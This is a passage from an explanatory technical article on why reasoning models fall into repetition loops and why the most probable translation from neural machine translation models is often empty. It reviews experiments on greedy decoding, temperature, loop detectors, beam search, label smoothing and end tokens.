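These rates depend on a strict definition of a loop. Counting any ten-token sequence that appears ten times would raise QwQ-32B's rate from 4 to 49 percent. But Pipis and colleagues read the additional responses and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

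### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained small transformers on an artificial task to study the learning errors directly. The network receives a graph as a list of connections and must write a walk from a start point to a goal. The start leads to a junction with five branches, only one of which ends at the goal. The labels of the points change from graph to graph, so the network cannot memorize the route.

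At the junction, the walks in the training data make one of three kinds of move:

- With probability 0.5, they take the correct branch.
- With probability 0.2, they take one of the four wrong branches.
- With probability 0.3, they go back to the start.

Going back to the start stands for the easy, circular steps in a chain of thought, such as restating the problem. It is easy to learn because the start is given in the input. Choosing the correct branch is hard because the network has to trace the connections back from the goal before it writes the first step. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that transformers fail to learn to make this choice in a similar task, although they learn to follow a branch once they are on it.

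Suppose the network cannot tell the five branches apart. The likelihood objective then trains it to split their total probability of 0.7 evenly, so each branch gets 0.14. Returning to the start still has a probability of 0.3, which makes it the most probable single move. Greedy decoding therefore keeps moving back and forth between the junction and the start.

In general, if the circular step has probability *p* in the training data and the useful step is indistinguishable from *n* − 1 others, the network gives them:

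$$q_{\text{circular}} = p, \qquad q_{\text{useful}} = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With *p* = 0.3, going back is the most likely step once there are three branches, since each branch then has a probability of about 0.23 (0.7/3). This doesn't require any attitude to risk, although Pipis and colleagues call it risk aversion. The network's predictions are as accurate as they can be when the correct branch is unknown, but greedy decoding always picks the most likely step, so the model keeps going back and gets stuck in a loop.

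A transformer has access to the whole walk so far, so it could in principle detect that it has been at the junction before. But under greedy decoding, the trained network, which had about 85 million parameters, alternated between the start and the junction and almost never reached the goal. With branches of two steps instead of four, the correct choice was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

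Smaller networks looped even on the short branches. At temperature 0, a two-layer network went back from the junction about 10 times per walk and a one-layer network about 53 times, while the full twelve-layer network never did. The small networks also assigned too high a probability to going back. In the one-layer network, that probability averaged 0.75 across visits to the junction, compared with 0.3 in the training data.

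A similar loop occurred in a real chain of thought. In one AIME problem, twelve letters are paired up and each pair is sorted into a two-letter "word". The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the pairings correctly, then kept repeating that each word is a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did.

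They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a key insight into the problem. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only 1 of the student's. This fits the explanation well, since the student gave the useful step far too little probability. However, the test covered only one problem, and unlike in the graph, nobody can list every possible next step in a real reasoning chain.

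### When the same error keeps coming back

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the training walks take each of the five branches with probability 0.2 and return to the start only after reaching a wrong end. A network that learned this perfectly would also give each branch equal probability.

A trained network's probabilities are always slightly off. Suppose it gives branches A to E at a junction probabilities of 0.23, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.17, and the goal is at the end of D. Greedy decoding takes A, reaches a wrong end and returns to the junction. If the errors were independent at each visit, another branch would soon have the highest probability, but if they stay the same, greedy decoding takes A every time and never reaches D.

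In the experiment, the most probable branch was the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction. Under greedy decoding, the walks visited their most-visited branch almost 12 times on average, and only 44 percent reached the goal.

Self-reinforcement could explain part of this, since each visit to a branch adds another copy of it to the text. However, the second most probable branch, which greedy decoding never selects, also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits. The errors must therefore persist for some other reason as well.

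Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks to slightly favor untried branches. Lowering the probability of each visited branch by 0.1 was enough to stop greedy decoding from repeating any branch, and every walk reached the goal. This suggests that teachers' chains of thought should show students what to do after a failed attempt, but they did not test this on a real reasoning model.

The two causes can also combine. In a version with ten branches, the training walks took the correct branch half the time and divided the other half equally among four wrong ones. After the network tries a wrong branch, the text so far shows that this branch is one the training walks would explore, so its probability is 0.125. The other nine still can't be told apart and share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The branch that just failed is therefore the most probable. Under greedy decoding,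 only 15 percent of these walks reached the goal.

OpenThinker3-1.5B got into this kind of loop on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. When QwQ-32B continued the text from the first contradiction, it found the error every time. But when it continued from a later loop in the same chain, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. A long, confused text can evidently make a model loop even if that model would have avoided the original mistake.

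### A few loops in the training data

Self-reinforcement can make a loop harder to leave once it has begun. This did not happen by default in the graph task, where the probability of going back stayed roughly constant or fell as a walk looped. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the junction, the probability rose toward 1 in most walks as the loop continued.

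This result weakens an argument from research on older models, that human text contains too few repeated sentences for models to learn loops from it. In this small task, at least, a rare pattern was enough for the network to learn to loop. A loop was unlikely at the start of a walk, but a walk that had already repeated several times was almost certainly a loop.

### What a higher temperature can fix

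A higher temperature breaks loops because it lets the model take steps other than the most probable one. How much this helps depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. For the two five-branch examples above, one can calculate how many visits to the junction a walk needs, on average, before it takes the correct branch:

| Temperature | Correct branch hard to learn | Small persistent errors |
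| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | never takes it | never takes it |
| 0.2 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Training walks | 2 | 5 |

The calculation assumes that the probabilities are the same at every visit. With small persistent errors, even a low temperature ends the loop, and a temperature of 1 comes close to the ideal. With a hard choice, a temperature of 1 also ends the loop, but the walk needs more than three times as many attempts as the training walks. Raising the temperature further would hardly help, because no temperature can favor the correct branch over branches that the network cannot distinguish from it. Even an equal choice among all six moves would give the correct branch a probability of only 0.17.

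The measured lengths follow this pattern. At a temperature of 1, walks by the network with small persistent errors averaged 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner. With the hard choice, its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for the perfect learner, and 72 percent reached the goal within the length limit, while nearly all of the perfect learner's did. The real student models also wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, where loops had largely disappeared.

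Pipis and colleagues write that most developers advise users to run reasoning models at a high enough temperature to avoid looping. They cite the download pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. This advice is good evidence that developers have encountered loops, but it does not show how often loops occur at the recommended settings.

### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

Some tasks cause more looping than contest problems do. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test called LoopBench from tasks that they had seen cause loops. It has 700 problems of seven types. Three types require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require many steps that depend on earlier ones, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

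Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat a string of digits, from statement loops, which repeat one or more sentences. The table shows some of their results. They ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the last three models through their developers' services at default settings with reasoning on.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
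| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops are common with and without reasoning, while statement loops are mostly a problem of reasoning models.

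LoopBench's rates for numerical loops may be too high. LoopBench counts a numerical loop when repeated digits fill more than 500 tokens, on the grounds that no problem requires more than 500 digits. One of its published examples requires 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. A correct answer would contain 700 zeros and, at one token per digit, would count as a loop. This problem does not affect the rates for statement loops.

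Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. This conflicts less with Pipis and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Size predicts little across model families, since Qwen3-8B loops less than the much larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but statement loops become rarer with size within both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families. Duan and colleagues also cite a stable distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with a total loop rate of 15 percent. This shows that distillation doesn't always cause heavy looping, but not that distilled models loop as rarely as the models they were distilled from.

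More random sampling reduced most loops. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92 percent of the problems at a temperature of 0.1 and on 19 percent at a temperature of 1, though the higher setting also allowed more candidate tokens. In Phi-4-reasoning, statement loops fell from 33 to 9 percent, but numerical loops rose from 20 to 39 percent.

### How strong is the evidence on commercial models?

LoopBench is one of the few sources of measured loop rates for commercial systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5 percent of its problems, which were chosen to cause loops, and almost all of these loops were numerical. Neither model looped on the 2025 AIME problems or on 200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. Both looped slightly more often on LoopBench with reasoning switched off.

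These figures support the claim that leading commercial models can loop, but they are weak evidence about everyday use. The comparison with open models is also uneven because the decoding settings differed.

LoopBench does not cover the later Gemini 3 or Claude Opus 4.6. A user's example of either model looping would show that the failure still occurs, but not whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it. Only repeated tests with known settings could show how often it happens.

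### Ideas repeat before words do

A statement loop seems to begin before any sentence repeats exactly. Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each sentence in a looping chain and sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar averages. Well before the text repeated word for word, the chain was cycling through the same few groups. The sentences in each group were worded differently but served the same purpose, such as announcing a new approach or rejecting an assignment. The published examples come from two models, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

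Just before a loop, words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe" became unusually frequent, and the model attended more to earlier copies of them. Duan and colleagues infer that the model can't make progress in its reasoning, and that the concentrated attention then causes the loop. Their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal chains shows only that these changes occur together with looping. A model stuck on a hard problem might write "Wait" more often without the word causing the loop.

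They suggest that loops continue because of a V-shaped attention pattern. Attention is high at the beginning of the text, where the attention sinks are, low in the middle, and high again over the most recent tokens. Those recent tokens normally contain useful context, but in a loop they contain little except the repeated passage, so the model mostly receives information that supports repeating it again. This evidence is also correlational, but it fits the LoopGuard experiments, where deleting the repeated text from the cache ended most loops.

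### Predicting a loop

If ideas repeat before words do, a program could raise an alarm early. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to give each sentence a score *x* for how much it resembles a loop. One high score may mean nothing, so they add up the scores with a method called cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

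$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here *r* is the average score in normal chains. The sum grows only when a score is above *r*, and it cannot fall below zero. The program raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

In this invented example, *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 2, and an alarm requires two sentences above it:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
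| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score *x* | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Sum *S* | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The isolated high score at sentence 2 has no effect, but the steady run from sentence 4 raises an alarm at sentence 6.

Across eight models, the method caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal chains.

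That is a serious limitation because the test sets contained about as many looping chains as normal ones. If only 50 of 1,000 chains looped, then at the rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B the program would catch 38 of them and interrupt 266 normal chains, so only one alarm in eight would be correct.

An alarm can trigger an instruction to conclude and give the answer. Inserting this instruction after a statement loop had begun led 58 to 82 percent of chains to finish reasoning within 4,000 tokens. Inserting it at the early alarm raised these figures by 2 to 8 percentage points. Duan and colleagues did not report how many of the resulting answers were correct.

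### Is a looping model "self-aware"?

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about hidden states. They split chains of thought at blank lines, used a separate language model to compare the passages, and labeled a passage "word salad" if it meant almost the same as an earlier one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these passages made up more than 55 percent of the tokens that three R1-Distill models generated under greedy decoding.

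Xie and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the blank line after each passage. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it correctly classified whether the model was in a loop 88 to 94 percent of the time in seven of eight tests, and 78 percent of the time in the other, AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6. They conclude from these results that reasoning models are "self-aware" when trapped in loops.

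The classifier shows that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes looping from normal text. This is unsurprising, because hidden states represent the preceding text, which is repetitive during a loop. Duan and colleagues found that the hidden states of repeated tokens become almost identical after several cycles, which should make them easy to recognize. The classifier could detect a loop this way even if the model itself did not use the information.

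The training labels could also let the classifier gain accuracy by detecting how long the text has become. Xie and colleagues labeled every passage before the start of a loop as normal and every passage after it as word salad, so in a looping chain the word salad always comes later. Chains without loops limit this effect because their late passages are labeled normal, but they may not remove it.

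For "self-aware" to mean more than this, the model itself would have to use the information. Xie and colleagues did not test this by asking a model in the middle of a loop whether it was repeating itself, or by changing the part of the hidden state that the classifier reads to see whether the loop ended. Under greedy decoding, 82 to 99 percent of the passages after the start of a loop were still word salad in the two models they examined, so whatever information was present rarely led the model out of the loop.

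In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B was working on a puzzle about liars when it wrote that it was at a loss and should try another approach. It then repeated the whole passage, including the part about trying another approach.

The detector is useful whether or not the model is self-aware. After two word-salad passages in a row, Xie and colleagues' program cuts off the response and prompts the model to finish within a fixed number of tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, the program shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's greedy responses by 54 percent, while accuracy fell from 45.0 to 42.4 percent. At a temperature of 0.6, where the model looped less, it shortened responses by only 14 percent and left accuracy unchanged. Some responses started looping again after the cut.

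## Why is the most probable translation so often empty?

In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that widening the beam improves translations only up to a point. Beyond a certain beam size, translations became shorter and worse, an effect researchers call the beam search curse. A wider beam compares more candidates, so it should find more probable translations, and these should be better if the model's probabilities are a good guide to quality.

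Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, tested whether search was missing translations that a German-English model would score higher. They collected the model's 50 best candidates and the 50 best from a stronger combination of models, then had the first model score both lists. On a test of telephone conversations, it gave its highest score to a candidate from the second list for only 2.5 percent of sentences, so they concluded that the search algorithms were good enough. But the test could not reveal a text that beam search regularly drops, such as the empty output, because beam search had produced both lists.

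### How a wider beam finds the empty output

Suppose a model translates the German greeting "Hallo zusammen", which can become "hello all" or "hi all". These are its invented probabilities:

| Beginning of the output | All outputs that begin this way | The output that ends here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 1 | 0.20 |
| hello | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| hi | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| hello all | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| hi all | 0.175 | 0.15 |

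No other beginning has more than 0.06.

With a beam size of 2, the first step keeps "hello" (0.40) and "hi" (0.35) and drops the empty output (0.20). The search then returns "hello all" (0.18). With a beam size of 3, the empty output survives the first step. Two steps later, multiplying by the remaining token probabilities has lowered the two translations to 0.18 and 0.15, so the search returns the empty output, which is still at 0.20.

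The empty output is the most probable, even though the model assigns it a probability of only 0.20. The two correct translations have a combined probability of 0.33, but each is below 0.20.

Murray and Chiang describe an example in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). The English sentence is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing." At the first step, the empty translation ranks 622nd among the candidates, with a log-probability of −10.1, so any ordinary beam drops it. By the third step, the correct translation's log-probability is below −10.1, so a beam wide enough to keep the empty translation would return it.

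### A search that cannot miss the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to search for the mode without search errors. Continuing a text never raises its probability, so an unfinished text that is already less probable than some complete text cannot be continued into the mode. The program can discard it and all its continuations, a step called pruning.

The program first runs ordinary beam search. The probability of the result is the initial bar that other texts have to clear. The program then follows one beginning at a time, and raises the bar whenever it finds a more probable complete text. In the greeting example, the bar starts at 0.18, the probability of "hello all":

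1. The empty output has 0.20, so the bar rises to 0.20.
2. "Hello" has 0.40 and could still lead to something better. Ending there gives only 0.12, so the program moves on to "hello all" (0.24). Ending there gives 0.18, and every longer text has at most 0.06.
3. "Hi" has 0.35. Ending there gives 0.14, and "hi all" has 0.175, which is already below the bar. The program never looks at what comes after it.
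4. All other beginnings are below the bar.

This proves that the empty output is the most probable one. The program tries the end token first at every step, which doesn't change the result but saves work, because finding a complete text early sets a higher probability for the remaining candidates to beat.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 English sentences from a standard news test set, using a German translation model of ordinary size.

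| Decoding | BLEU | Length compared with the reference | Search errors | Empty outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The system was useless when the search always found the most probable translation. Beam search worked because it missed that translation for more than half of the sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such a system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors".

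Most of those search errors occurred on sentences whose most probable translation was empty. Beam search with a beam size of 10 never returned an empty translation, so it made an error on every one of these sentences, which were 51.8 percent of the total. On the remaining sentences, it missed the most probable translation only about one time in eight. A beam size of 100 took ten times as long and still made search errors on 53.6 percent of all sentences.

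The mode was empty most often for long sentences, including almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. It was also empty for 47.7 percent of sentences with a recurrent model and 41.2 percent with a convolutional one. A larger transformer, which had the best BLEU score of the four models under beam search, still had an empty mode for 25.8 percent of sentences.

Other researchers have repeated the result. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most probable translation was empty for 57.7 percent of 2,002 sentences with a Chinese-English model. In *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), Yan, Meng and colleagues found the same for 64.7 percent of sentences with an English-German model.

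### Can a length rule fix it?

The simplest fix is to forbid very short outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. Many of the most probable translations under this constraint were still only 30 to 50 percent as long as the source, so the empty output is the extreme case of a general bias toward short translations.

They then ran exact search with the output length fixed. When the length matched the beam search translation, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. When it matched the human reference, exact search scored 37.9. At these lengths, the most probable text was a reasonable translation.

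These scores are higher than the earlier ones because they cover only 48.3 percent of the test set. Constrained searches are slow, and Stahlberg and Byrne stopped searching for a sentence's translation after a day. The sentences they finished were probably easier, since unconstrained exact search scored 27.2 on them and only 2.1 on the full set.

A real system does not know the right length in advance, so developers usually adjust the score instead:

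- **Length normalization** divides the log-probability by the length. In the greeting example, "hello all" has a log-probability of −1.71 over three tokens, or −0.57 per token. The empty output has −1.61 over one token, so "hello all" wins.
- **A word reward** adds a fixed bonus for each word. With a bonus of 0.1, "hello all" rises to −1.51 and also beats the empty output.

Ordinary pruning is unsafe with these scores, because an extra token can now raise a text's score. For length normalization, Stahlberg and Byrne solved this by keeping a separate bar for each possible length. These are the results on the same part of the test set:

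| Decoding | BLEU, raw score | Length, raw score | BLEU, normalized | Length, normalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam size 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Beam size 30 | 36.7 | 0.98 | 36.3 | 1.04 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 0.74 | 36.4 | 1.03 |

Length normalization removed most of the damage from exact search. Stahlberg and Byrne still say the underlying problem remains, because no normalized result reached plain beam search's score of 37.0. That is a harsh conclusion to draw from a gap of 0.6 points. With normalization, exact search did as well as beam search, so the small loss seems to come from the normalized score, which makes translations slightly too long.

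The stronger objection is practical: a length correction often works for only one beam size, and developers have to tune it again for another. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) add in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* that rankings in translation competitions still depended heavily on how well each team guessed the length bonus for a hidden test set.

Correcting for length may also not solve the problem completely. Eikema and Aziz argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that length bias is not its only cause, citing work that compared texts of the same length.

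### Why doesn't training rule out empty translations?

A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer translations tend to be less probable, but this alone does not explain why the most probable translation is often empty. Shi and colleagues trained on data that contained no empty translations. Training should therefore keep lowering the probability of the end token at the first position until even a long correct translation is more probable than the empty one.

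Older statistical translation systems had explicit safeguards against output that was too short. Some estimated how many target words each source word should produce, and others could not stop until they had translated every part of the source. Even so, their designers needed to add a word reward, which raised a translation's score for each word it contained. A neural model has to learn when to stop. In earlier work, Shi found a unit in one network that counted up as the network read source words and back down as it produced target words. The end token became probable when the count returned to zero.

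In a modern model, the probability of an empty output is small but hardly depends on the source. *Making the Most of your Model* found that it averaged about 0.01% for short sentences and 0.009% for long ones. The probability of any particular correct translation falls much faster with length. If its tokens have an average probability of 0.6, it drops below 0.01% after 19 tokens. A longer sentence also has more acceptable translations, which share the probability.

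When the most probable translation is empty, the model must be giving too much probability to the empty output or too little to the correct translation. Shi and colleagues found a cause of each.

### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct token, usually to about 0.9, and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. Developers use it to keep a model from becoming overconfident, and it often improves translation quality.

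Shi and colleagues trained German-English models with and without it. They then compared the empty output with a typical 20-word translation:

| Training | Average log-probability per token | 20-word translation | Empty output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without smoothing | −0.40 | −8.0 | −8.94 |
| With smoothing | −0.51 | −10.2 | −9.41 |

In this example, the correct translation is more probable than the empty output without smoothing. Smoothing lowers both probabilities, but it lowers the translation's by so much that the empty output becomes the more probable of the two.

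Turning smoothing off is not enough to fix the problem for long sentences. Based on the same averages, the translation is less probable than the empty one from 19 tokens on with smoothing and from 23 tokens on without it.

The size of the drop agrees well with a calculation by Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*. Suppose the true probability of a token is *q*. A model that learns its smoothed targets perfectly gives that token:

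$$\hat{p} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

Here α is the amount of smoothing, usually 0.1, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. For probable tokens the last term is negligible, so smoothing multiplies the probability of each token in a translation by 0.9. This changes the log-probability by log 0.9, or about −0.105, per token. In the four translation directions that Shi and colleagues tested, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.10 or 0.11.

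Liang and colleagues also derive a maximum length for translations that can outrank the empty output. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the last term guarantees the empty output a probability of at least 0.1/32,000. No token can have a probability much above 0.9, so a translation of 121 tokens has a probability of at most about 0.9^121, which is less than that minimum. A perfectly trained model would therefore rank the empty output above every translation of 121 or more tokens, even one whose tokens all had the highest possible probability.

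Real networks give some words probabilities below this minimum. In the smoothed German-English model of Shi and colleagues, the least probable first word had a log-probability of −17.7, while the minimum would be about −12.6. The end token, at −9.41, was about 25 times as probable as the minimum, so something other than smoothing must keep its probability that high.

Three experiments give different estimates of how much smoothing matters. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, counted how often the empty output was more probable than the beam search output with a beam size of 5. This count is an upper limit on how often the empty output is the most probable one, because another output could be more probable than both.

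| Experiment | Measure | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues, German-English | Empty output at beam size 512 | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, English-German | Empty mode | 34.9% | 64.7% |
| Peters and Martins, English-German | Empty output beats beam search | 13.0% | 30.3% |

Smoothing made the problem worse every time, but a substantial share of empty outputs remained without it.

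Liang and colleagues tried to undo smoothing after training. Their correction subtracts a small amount from every probability, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. It keeps the candidates in the same order at every step, so it has no effect on greedy decoding. At a beam size of 200, subtracting the theoretically correct amount raised the English-German BLEU score from 37.2 to 38.0, close to the 38.2 of a model trained without smoothing.

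Subtracting a thousand times as much, about 0.3 percent, raised the score further, to 39.3. That amount is far more than the typical probability of an empty output, so the correction was probably removing many empty outputs altogether. The score was still below the 40.0 that the uncorrected model reached with a beam size of 4.

### One end token for every length

The end token never comes first in the training data of Shi and colleagues, so it should be among the least probable choices as a first token. But in their unsmoothed German-English model, it had a log-probability of −8.94 in that position, compared with −27.5 for the least probable word.

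They attribute this gap to the use of the same end token for translations of every length. A network computes a token's raw score by comparing the current hidden state, *h*ₜ, with a fixed list of numbers for that token, *e*:

$$P(\text{end at step } t) \propto \exp(h_t \cdot e_{\text{end}})$$

The model uses the same list of weights to score the end token at every step, even though the hidden state changes. Training adjusts these weights so that the end token gets a high score after 5, 12 or 30 words, wherever the training translations end. This also raises its score somewhat at lengths that never occurred in training, including zero.

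To test this, Shi and colleagues gave each length its own end token. A 12-word translation ended with a token reserved for 12-word translations, and the decoder could stop only with the token for the current length. An empty translation had to end with the token for length zero, which never appeared in training. The table shows the results for 200 sentences in each direction, at a beam size of 512. Lengths are relative to the reference.

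| Direction | Empty, shared token | Empty, separate tokens | Length, shared token | Length, separate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German to English | 52.5% | 2.5% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| English to German | 52.5% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 3.0% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.87 |

For German to English, the log-probability of the empty output fell from −9.41 to −30.7. A correct translation, at −0.51 per token, would have to be about 61 tokens long to fall that low.

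Shi and colleagues also exempted the new end tokens from label smoothing, so the experiment changed two things. The exemption can explain only a little of the improvement, since 43 percent of outputs were still empty when the model used a shared end token and no label smoothing. Sharing the end token is therefore a major cause of empty translations.

Sharing a single end token is only part of the cause of length bias, since the German-English translations were still 26 percent too short with separate end tokens. Shi and colleagues did not report BLEU scores for these models, so it is unclear whether the longer outputs were also better translations.

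### Uncertain training data

If the shared end token spreads probability to unseen lengths, the effect should be stronger when the right length is hard to predict. In the English-German data, knowing the length of the source sentence left about as much uncertainty about the target length as a choice among 27 equally likely lengths. In the Japanese-Chinese data, the figure was 12.

Shi and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by removing English-German sentence pairs with unusual lengths. All of these models had a shared end token and no label smoothing:

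| Training data | Equally likely target lengths | Empty outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All English-German pairs | 27.4 | 42.5% |
| Most common 75% of lengths | 12.4 | 20.0% |
| Most common 50% of lengths | 6.9 | 1.0% |
| Japanese-Chinese | 12.0 | 2.0% |

The trend supports the explanation, but filtering by length probably also removed bad translations, such as those that left out half of the source. Length uncertainty also cannot be the only difference between the languages, because the 75 percent version was about as predictable as the Japanese-Chinese data yet gave ten times as many empty outputs. The Japanese-Chinese test set included everyday expressions and dialogue, so shorter sentences may have contributed to the gap.

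Yan and colleagues got an even lower figure by adding machine translations of the source sentences to the training data. When they trained a new model on the expanded data, its most probable translation was empty for 0.93 percent of sentences, down from 64.7 percent, and its BLEU score rose from 27.2 to 28.1. They suspect that the extra data makes the model more confident. This fits the other results, because machine translations tend to be more uniform than human ones and therefore easier to predict.

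They also warn that the low figure doesn't mean the model is nearly perfect. When they scored each model's ten most probable outputs, this model still had much room for improvement.

Other researchers blame the likelihood objective, which never directly compares a complete translation with a shorter one. Shi and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Shen and colleagues in which training for a high expected BLEU score made the length problem disappear.

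### Giving the empty output zero probability

Softmax never rules out the empty output. Peters and Martins replaced it with entmax, a function that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. The version they used for translation is:

$$p_v = \max\left(0,\; \frac{z_v}{2}-\tau\right)^2$$

Here *z* is the raw score, and the function chooses the threshold τ so that the probabilities add up to one. Any token whose halved score is below τ gets nothing. In this invented first step, τ is about 0.18:

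| Token | Raw score | Softmax | Entmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hello | 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| hi | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| End token | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

If the end token has zero probability at the first step, beam search cannot produce an empty output at any beam size. A model with entmax learns during training which tokens to give zero probability, whereas truncation rules such as nucleus sampling set probabilities to zero only during decoding.

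Peters and Martins trained transformers for six translation directions, with 200,000 to 610,000 sentence pairs for each language pair. Without label smoothing, the empty output was more probable than the beam search result for 4 to 23 percent of sentences under softmax, and for less than 1 percent under entmax in every direction. Unsmoothed entmax also scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than the best softmax model in five of the six directions.

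Label smoothing can undo the benefit because it again trains the model to give every token some probability. With smoothing of 0.1, the entmax figure stayed below 1 percent between German and English but rose to 44 percent for English to Romanian. In three other directions, it varied widely between training runs. Peters and Martins suspect that the training data affects how easily a model learns to exclude bad outputs.

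### Are wide beams still harmful?

Translation systems still mostly use narrow beams. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives 4 to 10 as the typical beam width in production. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) recommends beam search for tasks with fairly predictable output length, such as translation and summarization.

Within the usual range, a wider beam often helps. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated English into 124 languages with the translation model NLLB-200. They tried beam sizes of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a beam size of 7 improved translation for roughly half of the languages. They left out very wide beams because earlier work had found them ineffective.

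Hirak and colleagues also tried to predict which languages gain from a wider beam, using features such as word order and the amount of text available in each language. These features explained 53 percent of the variation in how much more probable the translations became, but only 9 percent of the variation in how much better they became. Gains in probability and quality therefore seem to follow different patterns even at small beam sizes.

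Wider beams can also hurt language models on tasks other than translation. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), beam search ranked candidates by perplexity. Increasing the beam size from 1 to 4 made almost no difference for a Qwen model, but a Llama and a Mistral model did 5.4 and 3.9 points worse. When a separate reward model scored the candidates instead, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Perplexity already corrects for length, so a preference for short outputs is unlikely to be the main cause. The paper attributes the losses to overestimation. If the scores contain random errors, a search through more candidates is more likely to pick one whose score is too high.

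In one recent system, a wider beam fixed outputs that stopped too early. Mercado-Campos and Palmer (2026), in *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT*, describe a model that translates between Spanish and Masewalkopa, a variety of Nawatl spoken in Mexico City. With a beam size of 4, the model cut off some short outputs in the middle of a word, including the single word "nimitstlasohkamate". They first suspected that compressing the model to run on ordinary processors had caused this, but the uncompressed model had the same problem. Increasing the beam size to 8 eliminated the cut-offs in their set of short test inputs.

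This is compatible with the beam search curse. According to Mercado-Campos and Palmer, the complete word had a higher final score than the fragment, but the narrow beam dropped it too soon. A better search can correct this kind of search error. An empty translation, however, scores higher than the full one, so a better search is more likely to return it. Length bias also has little effect on single words, because their scores are products of only a few probabilities.

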